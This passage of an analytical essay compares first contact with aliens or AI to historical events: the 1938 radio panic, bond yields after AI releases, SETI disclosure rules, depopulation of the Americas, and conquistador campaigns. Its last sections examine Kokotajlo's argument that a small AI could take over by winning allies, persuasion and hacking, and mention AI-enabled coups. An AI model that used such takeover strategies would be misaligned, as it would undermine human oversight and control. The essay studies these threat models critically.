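The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow disputed this story in Slate (2013). A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only 2 per cent were listening to the play. None said they were listening to the news. Cantril had relied on a survey conducted six weeks later, after the sensational headlines, and its estimate of the audience was more than double any other. He also counted listeners who were "disturbed" or "excited" as having panicked. His researchers asked six New York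 hospitals, and none had a record of admitting anyone because of the broadcast. Pooley and Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was taking their advertising.

The telephone survey does not rule out that some people were frightened, since two per cent of the US population at the time would have been about 2.6 million people. Another historian, Brad Schwartz, told Michigan Public (2015) that the hysteria was real but "smaller than people tend to think", which is probably the safest reading. Even so, a realistic broadcast about hostile invaders produced no confirmed deaths and no mass flight.

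One reason may be that listeners could check what they heard by changing stations, ringing a friend or looking out of the window. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) traces this idea to Herta Herzog, who interviewed frightened listeners within weeks of the broadcast and noticed that it mattered whether people had "checked up" on the story.

From the 1950s onwards, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli and his colleagues studied how people behave in fires, floods and explosions, and found that they rarely fled in panic. People mostly looked for their families, helped strangers and left in an orderly way. Panic tended to occur when people believed that there was a way out but that it was about to close. These findings are less reassuring for central banks than they seem, because a bank run fits that description better than most natural disasters do: the bank really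 can run out of money.

### How investors react to news about AI

Economists can study real market reactions to AI because developers announce new capabilities every few weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that it could match leading American models at low cost. Nvidia, which makes the chips these models run on, lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value in one day. McCaw describes this kind of price swing, but it did not cause a bank run. Shareholders can sell their shares to someone else, but they cannot demand their money back from the company as depositors can from a bank.

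Share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI in the long run, because they also depend on which companies will make the profits. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed watching real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect to be dead by then. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

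A simple version of the theory is r = ρ + θg + m, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and m is the yearly chance of extinction. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If growth rose to 30 per cent a year, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate would be 31 per cent. With growth of 2 per cent and a 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8 per cent.

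In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues used data on inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries to support the link between growth and interest rates. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly mistaken.

Later evidence does not fit this prediction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. By the simple theory, long-term yields, the returns investors get by holding bonds until they mature, should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters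 on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

Andrews and Farboodi checked that the result did not depend on any one, two or three releases, and compared it with the effect of other events, such as central bank meetings. Still, 30 dates in three eventful years are too few to rely on heavily. Andrews and Farboodi also cannot tell why yields fell. Investors may have expected slower consumption growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Wealthy people who gained from AI may have put their profits into safe bonds, or investors may have expected AI to improve the government's finances.

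Economic theory is consistent with almost any change in bond yields after AI news. Maresca (2025) found in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that interest rates should rise substantially before transformative AI if a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control. Andrews and Farboodi cite a later model by Maresca in which good news about AI can lower yields. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that policymakers at the US Federal Reserve are also debating what AI means for interest rates. Changes in bond yields therefore show that investors take AI news seriously, but they don't show which future investors expect.

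If Chow and colleagues are right, news that convinced investors of imminent, enormous growth would raise real interest rates and so reduce the value of long-term bonds. An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of 100 in 20 years is worth 67 today at a real interest rate of 2 per cent. At 5 per cent it is worth 38, a loss of 44 per cent. Banks, insurers and pension funds hold many long-term bonds, and Silicon Valley Bank failed after its bonds lost a much smaller percentage of their value. Such news could therefore make some banks insolvent even if nobody feared AI. Fears about future jobs and wages could add to the losses, since people repay mortgages out of their pay.

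### Rules for announcing a detection

SETI researchers have tried to prepare for the first news by agreeing on how to release it. On 1 June 2026 they replaced their 2010 rules with the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). Under the declaration, anyone who finds a possible signal should have other organisations check it, ideally with different instruments and methods. Researchers need not disclose these checks until they have confirmed the discovery, but they may have to say something earlier to dispel rumours. If a candidate they have already reported turns out to be a false alarm, they should say so promptly.

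Under the declaration, the discoverers should tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations once the investigators agree that a signal is real. They should publish their data and keep copies in at least two places. Nobody should reply until the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies have held consultations. The declaration leaves the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement.

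In a press release from the International Academy of Astronautics (2026), Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, warned that "unverified claims could trigger confusion or panic" in an era of deepfakes. The declaration does not mention deepfakes, but it calls for tamper-proof records and asks institutions to answer reasonable questions from social media platforms. It also lets individual researchers refuse to deal with the media and asks their employers to keep them safe.

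Open data and independent checks are a sensible defence against fakes, because a forger who can make a convincing video of an astronomer still cannot make a signal appear in another country's telescope. This checking is similar to what Herzog's listeners did in 1938, although most people would have to trust someone else to do it. But peer review often takes months, while a rumour can go round the world in an hour, and depositors would not wait for the review before withdrawing their money.

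The first evidence may never become clear enough to announce. In *'We're not prepared!'* (Taylor, 2026), researchers expect it to be a blip in a dataset rather than the arrival of a spacecraft. The "Wow!" signal of 1977, a strong radio burst that lasted 72 seconds, was never detected again, and astronomers still disagree about what it was. Under the declaration, researchers should label speculation as speculation, but journalists and investors can still draw their own conclusions.

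The declaration also leaves out several ways the news could arrive. It covers the astronomical search for intelligent life but excludes UAP, so it would not apply to McCaw's scenario. It does not cover messages that people send into space before any detection. Because it is a set of commitments among researchers, it also cannot stop a government from announcing a discovery itself or keeping it secret.

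The comet 3I/ATLAS was a small test of how quickly other institutions might act. When it entered the solar system from interstellar space in 2025, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested it might be artificial. Other scientists criticised him for speculating without evidence, and it turned out to be a natural comet. Loeb told Taylor that he had asked the United Nations to set up a committee on how to respond to such objects. The UN suggested he try the International Astronomical Union. The union said forming a committee would take two years, by which time the comet would have been well past Jupiter on its way out of the solar system.

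## Disease, population loss and the limits of the colonial comparison

In the Americas after 1492, the newcomers' diseases often arrived before news of them did. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Francisco Pizarro. People who fear contact with aliens or AI often have the resulting population collapse in mind. Because AI systems carry no germs, the comparison depends on how much of the collapse was due to disease itself, and how much to conquest and the breakdown of the societies that disease struck.

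### How many people the Americas lost

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. Mexico had no comprehensive census until 1568, after several epidemics. Historians therefore estimate earlier populations from tribute lists, army sizes, baptisms, ruined houses and the amount of food the land could supply. Their estimates for 1492 range from 8 million to 112 million.

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, took 119 published population estimates for seven regions and calculated a total for every possible combination of regional figures. The median total is 60.5 million people, and the middle half of the totals lie between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Koch and colleagues gave every estimate the same weight, regardless of the study's quality. The estimates are also not all independent, because most modern figures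 for the island of Hispaniola start from the same report by a Spanish friar, Bartolomé de las Casas.

Only seven regional figures exist for the years after the main epidemics. Koch and colleagues therefore used the median of the published totals for the whole hemisphere, 6 million people in 1600. That implies a loss of 90 per cent, with a range of 87 to 92 per cent. The range is too narrow, because it includes uncertainty about the starting population but not about the 6 million. Published totals for 1600–1700 run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, and with 14.4 million survivors the loss would be 76 per cent.

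Genetic evidence gives a similar average. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates that effective population size, which reflects genetic diversity and is not a head count, fell by 90 per cent over about 20 generations. The estimated fall was 59 per cent on the Pacific coast and more than 99 per cent among some Mexican peoples.

The historian David S. Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, points out that a population can gradually lose 90 per cent of its people over a century if deaths exceed births by 2 or 3 per cent of the population each year. At 2.3 per cent, 1,000 people would fall to 98. But many places lost people much faster, and one epidemic followed another. If eight diseases arrive in turn and each kills 30 per cent of the remaining people, about 6 per cent of the original population survives.

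### What researchers have measured in Amazonia

Some Amazonian peoples met outsiders recently enough that researchers can use recorded deaths and censuses. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 32, or 18 per cent, within a year. The mean death rate was 25 per cent, and rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent.

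Later epidemics killed fewer people. The curve that Walker and colleagues fitted is 0.26 × exp(−0.036t), where t is the number of years since peaceful contact. Mortality starts at 26 per cent, halves about every 19 years and is below 1 per cent after a century. The curve accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so it is of little use for predicting what would happen to any one society.

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) examines censuses of surviving Brazilian societies. Where the records covered the crash, three out of four populations had fallen by more than 80 per cent. Much of the loss came before peaceful contact began, during years of raids and occasional encounters. Most populations were growing again within a decade of contact, at around 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a society that has lost 80 per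 cent of its people takes 41 years to regain its former size.

Some of this growth came from groups merging, and population recovery doesn't restore lost knowledge. Most of these epidemics disproportionately killed infants and the elderly, and the elderly knew the most about medicinal plants, rituals and past agreements with neighbours.

### How an epidemic breaks institutions

In a city of more than about 250,000 people, measles never dies out, so most adults had it as children and can nurse the sick. In a small, isolated village it may be absent for a lifetime, and when it returns almost everyone can catch it. Suppose 160 of a village's 180 people fall ill in the same fortnight. The other 20 have to fetch water, cook and care for them all, and some patients die because nobody brings them water.

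Food runs short months later because villagers were too sick to plant maize or join the autumn hunt. Hunger then weakens them before the next infection arrives. Infection also makes malnutrition worse, because fever increases the body's need for food while reducing appetite.

Epidemics also kill rulers and the people who might replace them. Heirs and advisers are especially exposed because they live close to the ruler. *Parasites or Cohabitants* lists the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac, the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and Huayna Capac's successor among the victims of smallpox, though historians are less sure what killed Huayna Capac. Two of Huayna Capac's other sons then fought a civil war over the throne.

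Even the ordinary work of government can spread an infection. In Fiji in 1875, the royal family held a series of conferences to tell regional and local leaders about a treaty with the British Empire. Jones recounts that measles spread down the political hierarchy through these conferences.

### The dispute over "virgin soil"

In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby defined "virgin soil" epidemics as those that strike people who have had no previous contact with the disease and are therefore almost defenceless against it. Crosby also stressed hunger and social chaos, but later writers often reduced his argument to the claim that Native Americans had "no immunity". Jones objects that this phrase confuses several explanations and makes the deaths seem inevitable.

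One explanation is that Europeans had inherited resistance through natural selection. Jones doubts this because smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which left little time for resistant genes to spread. Isolated Amazonian peoples such as the Yanomami also produce normal immune responses to measles and several vaccines. Jones finds it more plausible that Native Americans were vulnerable because they had not caught these diseases as children. But childhood exposure gives little protection against most pneumonia and diarrhoea, which may have killed more people than smallpox.

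Jones puts much more weight on war, displacement, forced labour and hunger. Spanish demands for food and labour left the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest with less to live on during droughts. Spanish sheep ruined farmland in Mexico. When smallpox reached the Mandan of the northern Plains in 1837, they had been short of food since the previous winter, and cold rain was keeping them inside crowded lodges.

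Losses varied widely, as this explanation would predict:

| Place | Period | Share of people lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas as a whole | 1492–1600 | About 90% | Koch and colleagues |
| Central Mexico | 1519–1568 | Up to 87% | Koch and colleagues |
| Huamanga, a region of Peru | 1532–1570 | 20% | Jones |
| Europe, in the Black Death | 1347–1351 | 30–50% | Koch and colleagues |
| Iceland, from smallpox | 1707–1709 | 20–25%, or 36% | Koch and colleagues; Jones |
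| Amazonia, in the median epidemic | 1875–2008 | 18% | Walker and colleagues |

Huamanga had a high birth rate, remote mountain settlements and shrewd leaders. Icelanders were of European descent, but smallpox had been absent for so long that few of them were immune, and it killed between a fifth and a third of them. A lack of recent exposure can therefore cause severe losses without any genetic weakness, though one epidemic of this size is far from a 90 per cent loss.

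Many scholars still favour a biological explanation. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes innate susceptibility as the more widely accepted hypothesis. Jones cannot measure how much each cause contributed, and thinks the share due to a lack of prior exposure is probably unknowable. Conquest cannot explain all of the population loss, because epidemics also devastated communities that colonists had not yet reached.

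The best evidence that biology did not fix the death toll comes from Amazonia. Walker, Kim Hill and colleagues report that round-the-clock treatment and extra food can reduce deaths to almost zero. Hill was present soon after several first contacts. In one Ache band in Paraguay, one person out of 25 died after contact in 1978. Missionaries gave the Yora of Peru good care for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks. These groups were tiny, and the carers had antibiotics that nobody had in 1520, but the Yora had the same genes before and after the missionaries left, so genes alone cannot explain those deaths.

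### Whether to contact isolated peoples

At least 50 isolated groups still live in lowland South America. In 2016 Brazil, Colombia and Peru had a policy of leaving them alone except in emergencies. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, called this policy misguided. They used satellite images to track the forest clearings of eight groups over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was growing. The other seven each had an estimated population below 120 and showed no sizeable growth.

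Walker and colleagues argue that these groups are not safely isolated, because loggers, miners and drug traffickers already bring them violence and disease but no doctors. People the researchers interviewed after past contacts said they had stayed away mostly because they feared extermination and slavery, and that they wanted steel tools. The researchers would leave growing groups alone. For the others, they recommend contact if a medical team can stay long-term, and stronger land protection if it can't.

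Supporters of the no-contact policy hold that isolated peoples have a right to refuse contact, and that nobody can ask for their consent without contacting them first. Brazil adopted the policy in 1987, after many people had died following contacts that its own officials organised. The satellite evidence is also less alarming than it first appears, because a group that clears the same area every year may be stable or may have turned from farming to hunting. The interviews could include only people who had survived contact.

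Much of the dispute depends on whether a government will pay for doctors in a remote forest for decades. Walker and colleagues themselves describe existing health care in these areas as underfunded and meagre. Where that is true, the Yora's experience is a strong argument for protecting the land and staying away.

### What remains without the germs

A radio message from aliens would carry no germs. Alien visitors might, but their microbes would probably be bad at infecting people. A virus needs its host's cells to read its genes, so an alien virus could not reproduce in human cells if the two used different chemistry. An organism that fed on organic matter, as mould does, could still damage crops or lungs. People might also use AI to design a disease, but that would be a deliberate attack rather than a side effect of contact.

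Asia and Africa suggest what happens when contact brings fewer new diseases. Much of their population had lived with smallpox and measles for centuries, and colonial rule did not reduce either continent's population by anything like 90 per cent. Yet by 1914 European states governed nearly all of Africa and much of Asia. New diseases therefore explain most of the deaths in the colonial comparison, but they were not necessary for the loss of political control.

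Measles was so destructive in a village because it disabled the nurses, farmers and leaders at the same time. A software fault can similarly disable many organisations at once if they rely on the same product. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. A hospital whose computers fail can normally send patients to another one, but not if both have failed. If most hospitals and banks came to rely on one AI model, a fault in it could have the same effect. The comparison has limits, since technicians can restore most computers within days, whereas a village that loses its farmers may take a generation to replace them.

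### The Columbus analogy

In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking compared a visit from aliens to the arrival of Christopher Columbus, which he said "didn't turn out very well for the native Americans". Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist who studies ideas about aliens and belonged to a SETI task group on the effects of detecting extraterrestrial intelligence, told The Walrus that this comparison usually leaves out a great deal. She agrees that contact was a cataclysm and uses the word "genocide". But many Indigenous peoples survived, and some are gaining in strength. After the first turmoil there were friendships, marriages and a slow merging of societies.

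Denning also objects to the method, observing in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006) that SETI scientists tend to rely on a single analogy where anthropologists would compare many cultures. Optimists who cite medieval Europe's recovery of Greek science also rely on one case. Denning writes that scholars of human societies rarely use one situation to predict another, because outcomes depend on many conditions. Fitting a curve to history does not solve this, since "the graph is not the mechanism". Her 1993 review, *Disease and Demography in the Americas*, had already criticised research on depopulation for focusing on numbers and neglecting politics. In *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), she asks whether past contacts are merely illustrations or could provide useful data about how people behave.

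An Indigenous studies working group, which the Berkeley SETI Research Center invited to contribute in 2018, takes a darker view of the same history. One member, David Delgado Shorter, set out the group's position in Live Science's *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn* (2023). The group regards contact as a long process that starts with planning, so listening for signals is already part of it. It also warns against ranking whole civilisations as more or less advanced. European explorers considered Native Americans inferior for having no writing, and this belief helped to justify forcing them into servitude.

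Shorter's main example is James Cook's voyage of 1768. The Royal Society, a British scientific academy, sent Cook to Tahiti to observe Venus crossing the Sun and forbade any colonial activity. The Crown gave him separate orders to map and claim territory, and the conquest of Australia and New Zealand followed. Shorter concludes that scientists' good intentions offer little protection when their funders want something else.

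This is a sound warning, but it applies poorly to SETI, because astronomers listening for a more capable civilisation are in the Tahitians' position rather than Cook's. It applies better to AI, where a company's researchers may sincerely want to build something harmless while its investors or its government have other plans. There is no evidence for the group's suggestion that aliens might resent being overheard and so become more likely to colonise Earth.

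Any list of past contacts also suffers from selection bias, because people remember collapses better than uneventful meetings. Norse sailors with iron weapons reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago, fought and traded with the local people, and left within a few years. Few people cite this contact when they discuss aliens. If 20 out of 100 contacts ended in collapse, and historians wrote about 90 per cent of the collapses but only 10 per cent of the rest, readers would find 18 collapses and 8 other contacts. They might conclude that 69 per cent of contacts end in collapse, rather than 20 per cent.

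Looking only at societies that survived can also make contact seem safer than it was. Hamilton and colleagues found that about 85 per cent of surviving populations had grown since contact, but roughly three-quarters of the known societies in the Brazilian Amazon had already died out. When those are included, only about a fifth of the original societies survived and grew. Nobody knows how strong each bias is, so the historical record cannot supply odds for a new contact.

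The deaths among the Yora can't establish how often contact leads to such losses, but they show that help from outsiders can become dangerous if it stops before people can manage without it. A hospital that uses AI to read its scans can check whether it faces a similar risk by finding out how many of its staff could still read them unaided.

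## How small forces conquered large states

Disease weakened the Aztec and Inca empires, but two Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men conquered them by seizing their rulers and recruiting those rulers' enemies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that these campaigns, and a Portuguese one in the Indian Ocean, help to show how an AI could take over. Takeover here means that newcomers, or a faction using them, gain lasting control of a society. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and had relied at first on Wikipedia, so his account needs some corrections.

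### Three campaigns

Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. The governor of Cuba had tried to stop the expedition, so Cortés had his men found a town on the Mexican coast, and its council gave him a new commission in the king's name. He disabled his ships so nobody could sail home. Two interpreters helped him learn about the politics inland: a shipwrecked Spaniard who spoke Maya, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and the Aztecs' language. The people of Cempoala, who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, gave him his first local warriors and porters.

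The state of Tlaxcala fought Cortés in September 1519 and then joined him. In November he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. The next spring the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, who attacked it by surprise at night and recruited most of the survivors. Meanwhile the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the revolt. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards murdered him, but Spanish witnesses blamed stones thrown by his own subjects, and historians disagree. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled. Cortés admitted to losing 150 of them, while Bernal Díaz, one of his soldiers, gave a figure above 800.

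The expedition would probably have ended there if Tlaxcala had turned the survivors away. Its leaders considered an Aztec peace offer but rejected it. Over the next ten months other cities changed sides, including Texcoco, one of the three cities that had ruled the empire together. Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts of 13 small warships over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlan. The besiegers cut off fresh water and most food to the city, which fell in August 1521.

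Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war and was camped near Cajamarca with an army of tens of thousands. Pizarro invited him to a meeting in the town square. Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants, few of them armed for battle. The Spaniards rushed out of the surrounding buildings, killed at least 1,500 people and captured him without losing a man. Horsemen and swordsmen did most of the killing. Pizarro had only about a dozen guns and four small cannon, although Kokotajlo describes a volley of gunfire.

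Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in a single afternoon in 1532. Atahualpa issued orders from captivity for eight months, and his generals held back for fear of endangering him. Pizarro collected a huge ransom but still executed him, then presented himself as a liberator to the supporters of Atahualpa's brother and rival. He ruled through another member of the royal family, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco rebelled, destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cuzco, the Inca capital. Thousands of Andean allies helped the Spaniards hold out. The last Inca stronghold fell only in 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture.

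Afonso de Albuquerque wanted ports that would give Portugal control of Indian Ocean trade. In 1510 a local sea captain, Timoja, told him that Goa was poorly defended. Albuquerque took it, lost it within three months and recaptured it in November. The next year he attacked Malacca with about 1,200 men, though the city had plenty of guns of its own. Chinese merchants who had quarrelled with its sultan lent him ships. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and merchants kept shipping spices to Egypt by that route.

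### Why weapons were not enough

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how numbers and fighting quality affect a battle. Suppose A attackers face B defenders. Each attacker puts defenders out of action at a rate of a per hour, and each defender puts attackers out of action at a rate of b per hour. If everyone can hit any enemy, as with aimed gunfire, the attackers' numbers fall at the rate bB and the defenders' at the rate aA. Dividing one rate by the other gives dA/dB = bB/(aA), so aA² − bB² stays constant. The attackers win a fight to the finish if aA² is larger than bB².

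Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it suffers over more people. A force outnumbered 100 to 1 therefore needs fighters 10,000 times as effective as the enemy's to be evenly matched.

In hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow road, most of the larger army has to wait its turn, so the two sides lose people in a fixed ratio and aA − bB stays constant. Under this linear law, the outnumbered force needs fighters only 100 times as effective. Fighting on Tenochtitlan's causeways was probably between the two cases, but no sword or helmet gives a soldier even a 100-fold advantage for months.

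By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521, and 80,000 to 300,000 warriors defended it. Historians usually count about 900 Spaniards. The figures for local warriors are much less certain, since Spanish writers had reason to exaggerate the size of the armies they defeated. Even so, the allies transform the calculation:

| Attackers | Defenders | Advantage needed per attacker, square law | Advantage needed per attacker, linear law |
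|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Spaniards alone | 80,000 | 6,400 times | 80 times |
| 1,000 Spaniards alone | 300,000 | 90,000 times | 300 times |
| 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 allies | 300,000 | 14 times | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 Spaniards and 200,000 allies | 300,000 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 allies | 80,000 | None | None |

The Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of the attacking force. They still mattered because their ships controlled the lake, their horsemen could break up formations in the open, and cities that distrusted one another could agree to follow an outsider.

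Lanchester's equations are of little use in explaining the Spanish victory at Cajamarca. If Atahualpa brought 6,000 attendants, they outnumbered the Spaniards 36 to 1, and under the square law each Spaniard would have had to be nearly 1,300 times as effective as an attendant for the two sides to be evenly matched. But the equations assume that both sides fight until one is destroyed. Most of the attendants could not fight, and the army outside the town never attacked. Pizarro had captured Atahualpa, who commanded that army, so he did not have to defeat it.

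### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo gives four reasons for thinking that the conquerors disprove the claim that an AI would need godlike technology to take over. The people he was replying to reasoned that an AI would start in one laboratory with little money, and would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

The conquistadors began with a tiny share of the world's resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, and Spain sent few reinforcements. But by the end of the campaign, most of central Mexico's warriors were on his side or out of the fight. This fits Kokotajlo's description of military takeover, in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small.

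Second, the conquerors' advantage in technology was arguably modest. Kokotajlo points out that their guns took about two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests such as that of the Canary Islands. However, the Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses or ocean-going ships, so the technological gap may have been larger than this suggests. The ships mattered most in the long run because they let Spain keep sending people to Mexico, while no Aztec army could reach Spain.

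The third reason is that Cortés and Pizarro knew little about the places they invaded, and the fourth is that the conquerors fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat other Spaniards halfway through his campaign, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war. Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI could occasionally take over "in mildly favorable circumstances" with only better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and persuasion. A later post, *Cortés, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, extends the analogy to rival AIs. It explicitly assumes that developers have failed to align AI systems with human goals and that several such systems compete.

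Readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquerors won. Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, but later withdrew it after reading what he called three giant history books. His best reply is that Albuquerque won without a plague or a civil war. He also argued that losing 90 per cent of its people would make an empire only about ten times weaker, leaving the invaders still heavily outmatched. This argument is too simple, because an army that loses its commanders may be unable to fight at all. But Tenochtitlan fell after only one smallpox epidemic, which also killed the Spaniards' allies, and most of Mexico's population loss came later.

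The other objection is that Kokotajlo chose unusual cases. He replies that three such successes from one small region and period can't be a coincidence. He also says he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he began writing, predicted he would find similar stories, and then found Albuquerque. This prediction is a weak test because lists of famous conquerors suffer from the same selection bias as lists of famous collapses. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved.

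Some of the failures were military defeats. The Maya drove Spanish expeditions out of Yucatán more than once. In 1510 Khoikhoi herders near the Cape of Good Hope killed more than 50 Portuguese, including Francisco de Almeida, who had just stepped down as viceroy in India. Albuquerque himself took part in a disastrous attack on Calicut the same year. The three campaigns therefore show only that small forces can sometimes conquer large states.

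### What historians add

Historians have questioned whether these were conquests by small forces. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards brought down great empires with astonishing speed. A passage from the book in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012) describes a local support force that vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. In 1560, the rulers of Huejotzingo, an allied city, reminded the king that their people had fought for Spain as far away as Guatemala.

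In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains what Spain's allies hoped to gain. He notes that Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztec empire for decades and had never been part of it, whereas Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling. Its leaders saw a chance to destroy an old enemy. Victorious cities in central Mexico usually demanded taxes and left the losers' politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect Spain to govern everyone directly. They kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, and to protect it they presented themselves as having always been loyal to Spain. Their pictures of the first meeting accordingly show gifts of turkeys, while a map by their Otomi neighbours shows Spaniards on horseback beheading people.

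After a victory, the conquerors still needed people to accept their rule. Winter explains in *Conquest* that Niccolò Machiavelli treated winning a state and keeping it as separate problems. People obey an established ruler partly out of habit, so a new one has to "appear ancient". This helps explain why Cortés and Pizarro ruled through captured or puppet emperors and kept using existing systems of tribute. The Tlaxcalans and Huejotzincans were also more useful to Spain as organised states than as defeated ones.

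The political scientist Jason Sharman applies a similar argument to the rest of the world. In *Myths of military revolution*, he finds that European expeditions overseas had almost none of the advantages described by the "military revolution" theory, which holds that constant war gave Europe the guns, drilled infantry and strong states that conquered other continents. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference towards powerful Asian and African states. In *Empires of the Weak*, he calls this expansion "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". According to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, Europeans gained large land empires in the Americas, where disease helped them, but mostly small coastal settlements in Africa and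 Asia.

Albuquerque took ports from fairly small states, so he is a poor example of a small force conquering a large one. The great land powers tolerated the Portuguese or beat them. Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522, and Portugal later got its base at Macau with Chinese permission. When England's East India Company went to war with the Mughal emperor in 1686, it ended up paying a fine and asking for a pardon.

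The economic historian Philip Hoffman gives more weight to European weapons, and he uses a "tournament" model to explain why Europe developed them faster. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P. Each unit of military effort costs one ruler c₁ and the other c₂, and each ruler's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If each chooses the effort that maximises their expected gain, the total effort is P/(c₁ + c₂). With a prize of 100 and costs of 1 each, the total effort is 50 and each ruler expects a net gain of 25. If the second ruler's cost rises to 4, the total effort falls to 20 and that ruler's expected gain falls to 4. If keeping an army also costs a fixed 5, the second ruler gives up and there is no war.

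Hoffman adds that armies learn by fighting, so more military effort leads to better weapons. Europe had many rulers of similar strength who fought often and used gunpowder. China often had no equal rival nearby, and its most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were little use. Hoffman and Sharman can both be right, although a reviewer in the New York Journal of Books thinks Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* reads like a refutation of Hoffman. Hoffman's model explains why Portuguese warships were so good, while Sharman explains why they did not let Portugal govern India.

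Invaders could take over the systems of tribute and command that had made the Aztec and Inca empires powerful. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture or capital to besiege. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had been a servant to the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia and knew how the Spaniards used horses. In 1553 his warriors killed Valdivia and everyone with him. The Mapuche learned to ride and formed their own cavalry. After another revolt in 1598, they destroyed or emptied the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641, and the Mapuche remained independent until the Chilean army occupied their land in the late nineteenth century.

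### When a human faction has AI on its side

Since allies did most of the fighting, Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between two groups of humans in which the one with AI advisers wins, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a version in which the humans stay in charge, and how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, also discusses the subject in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

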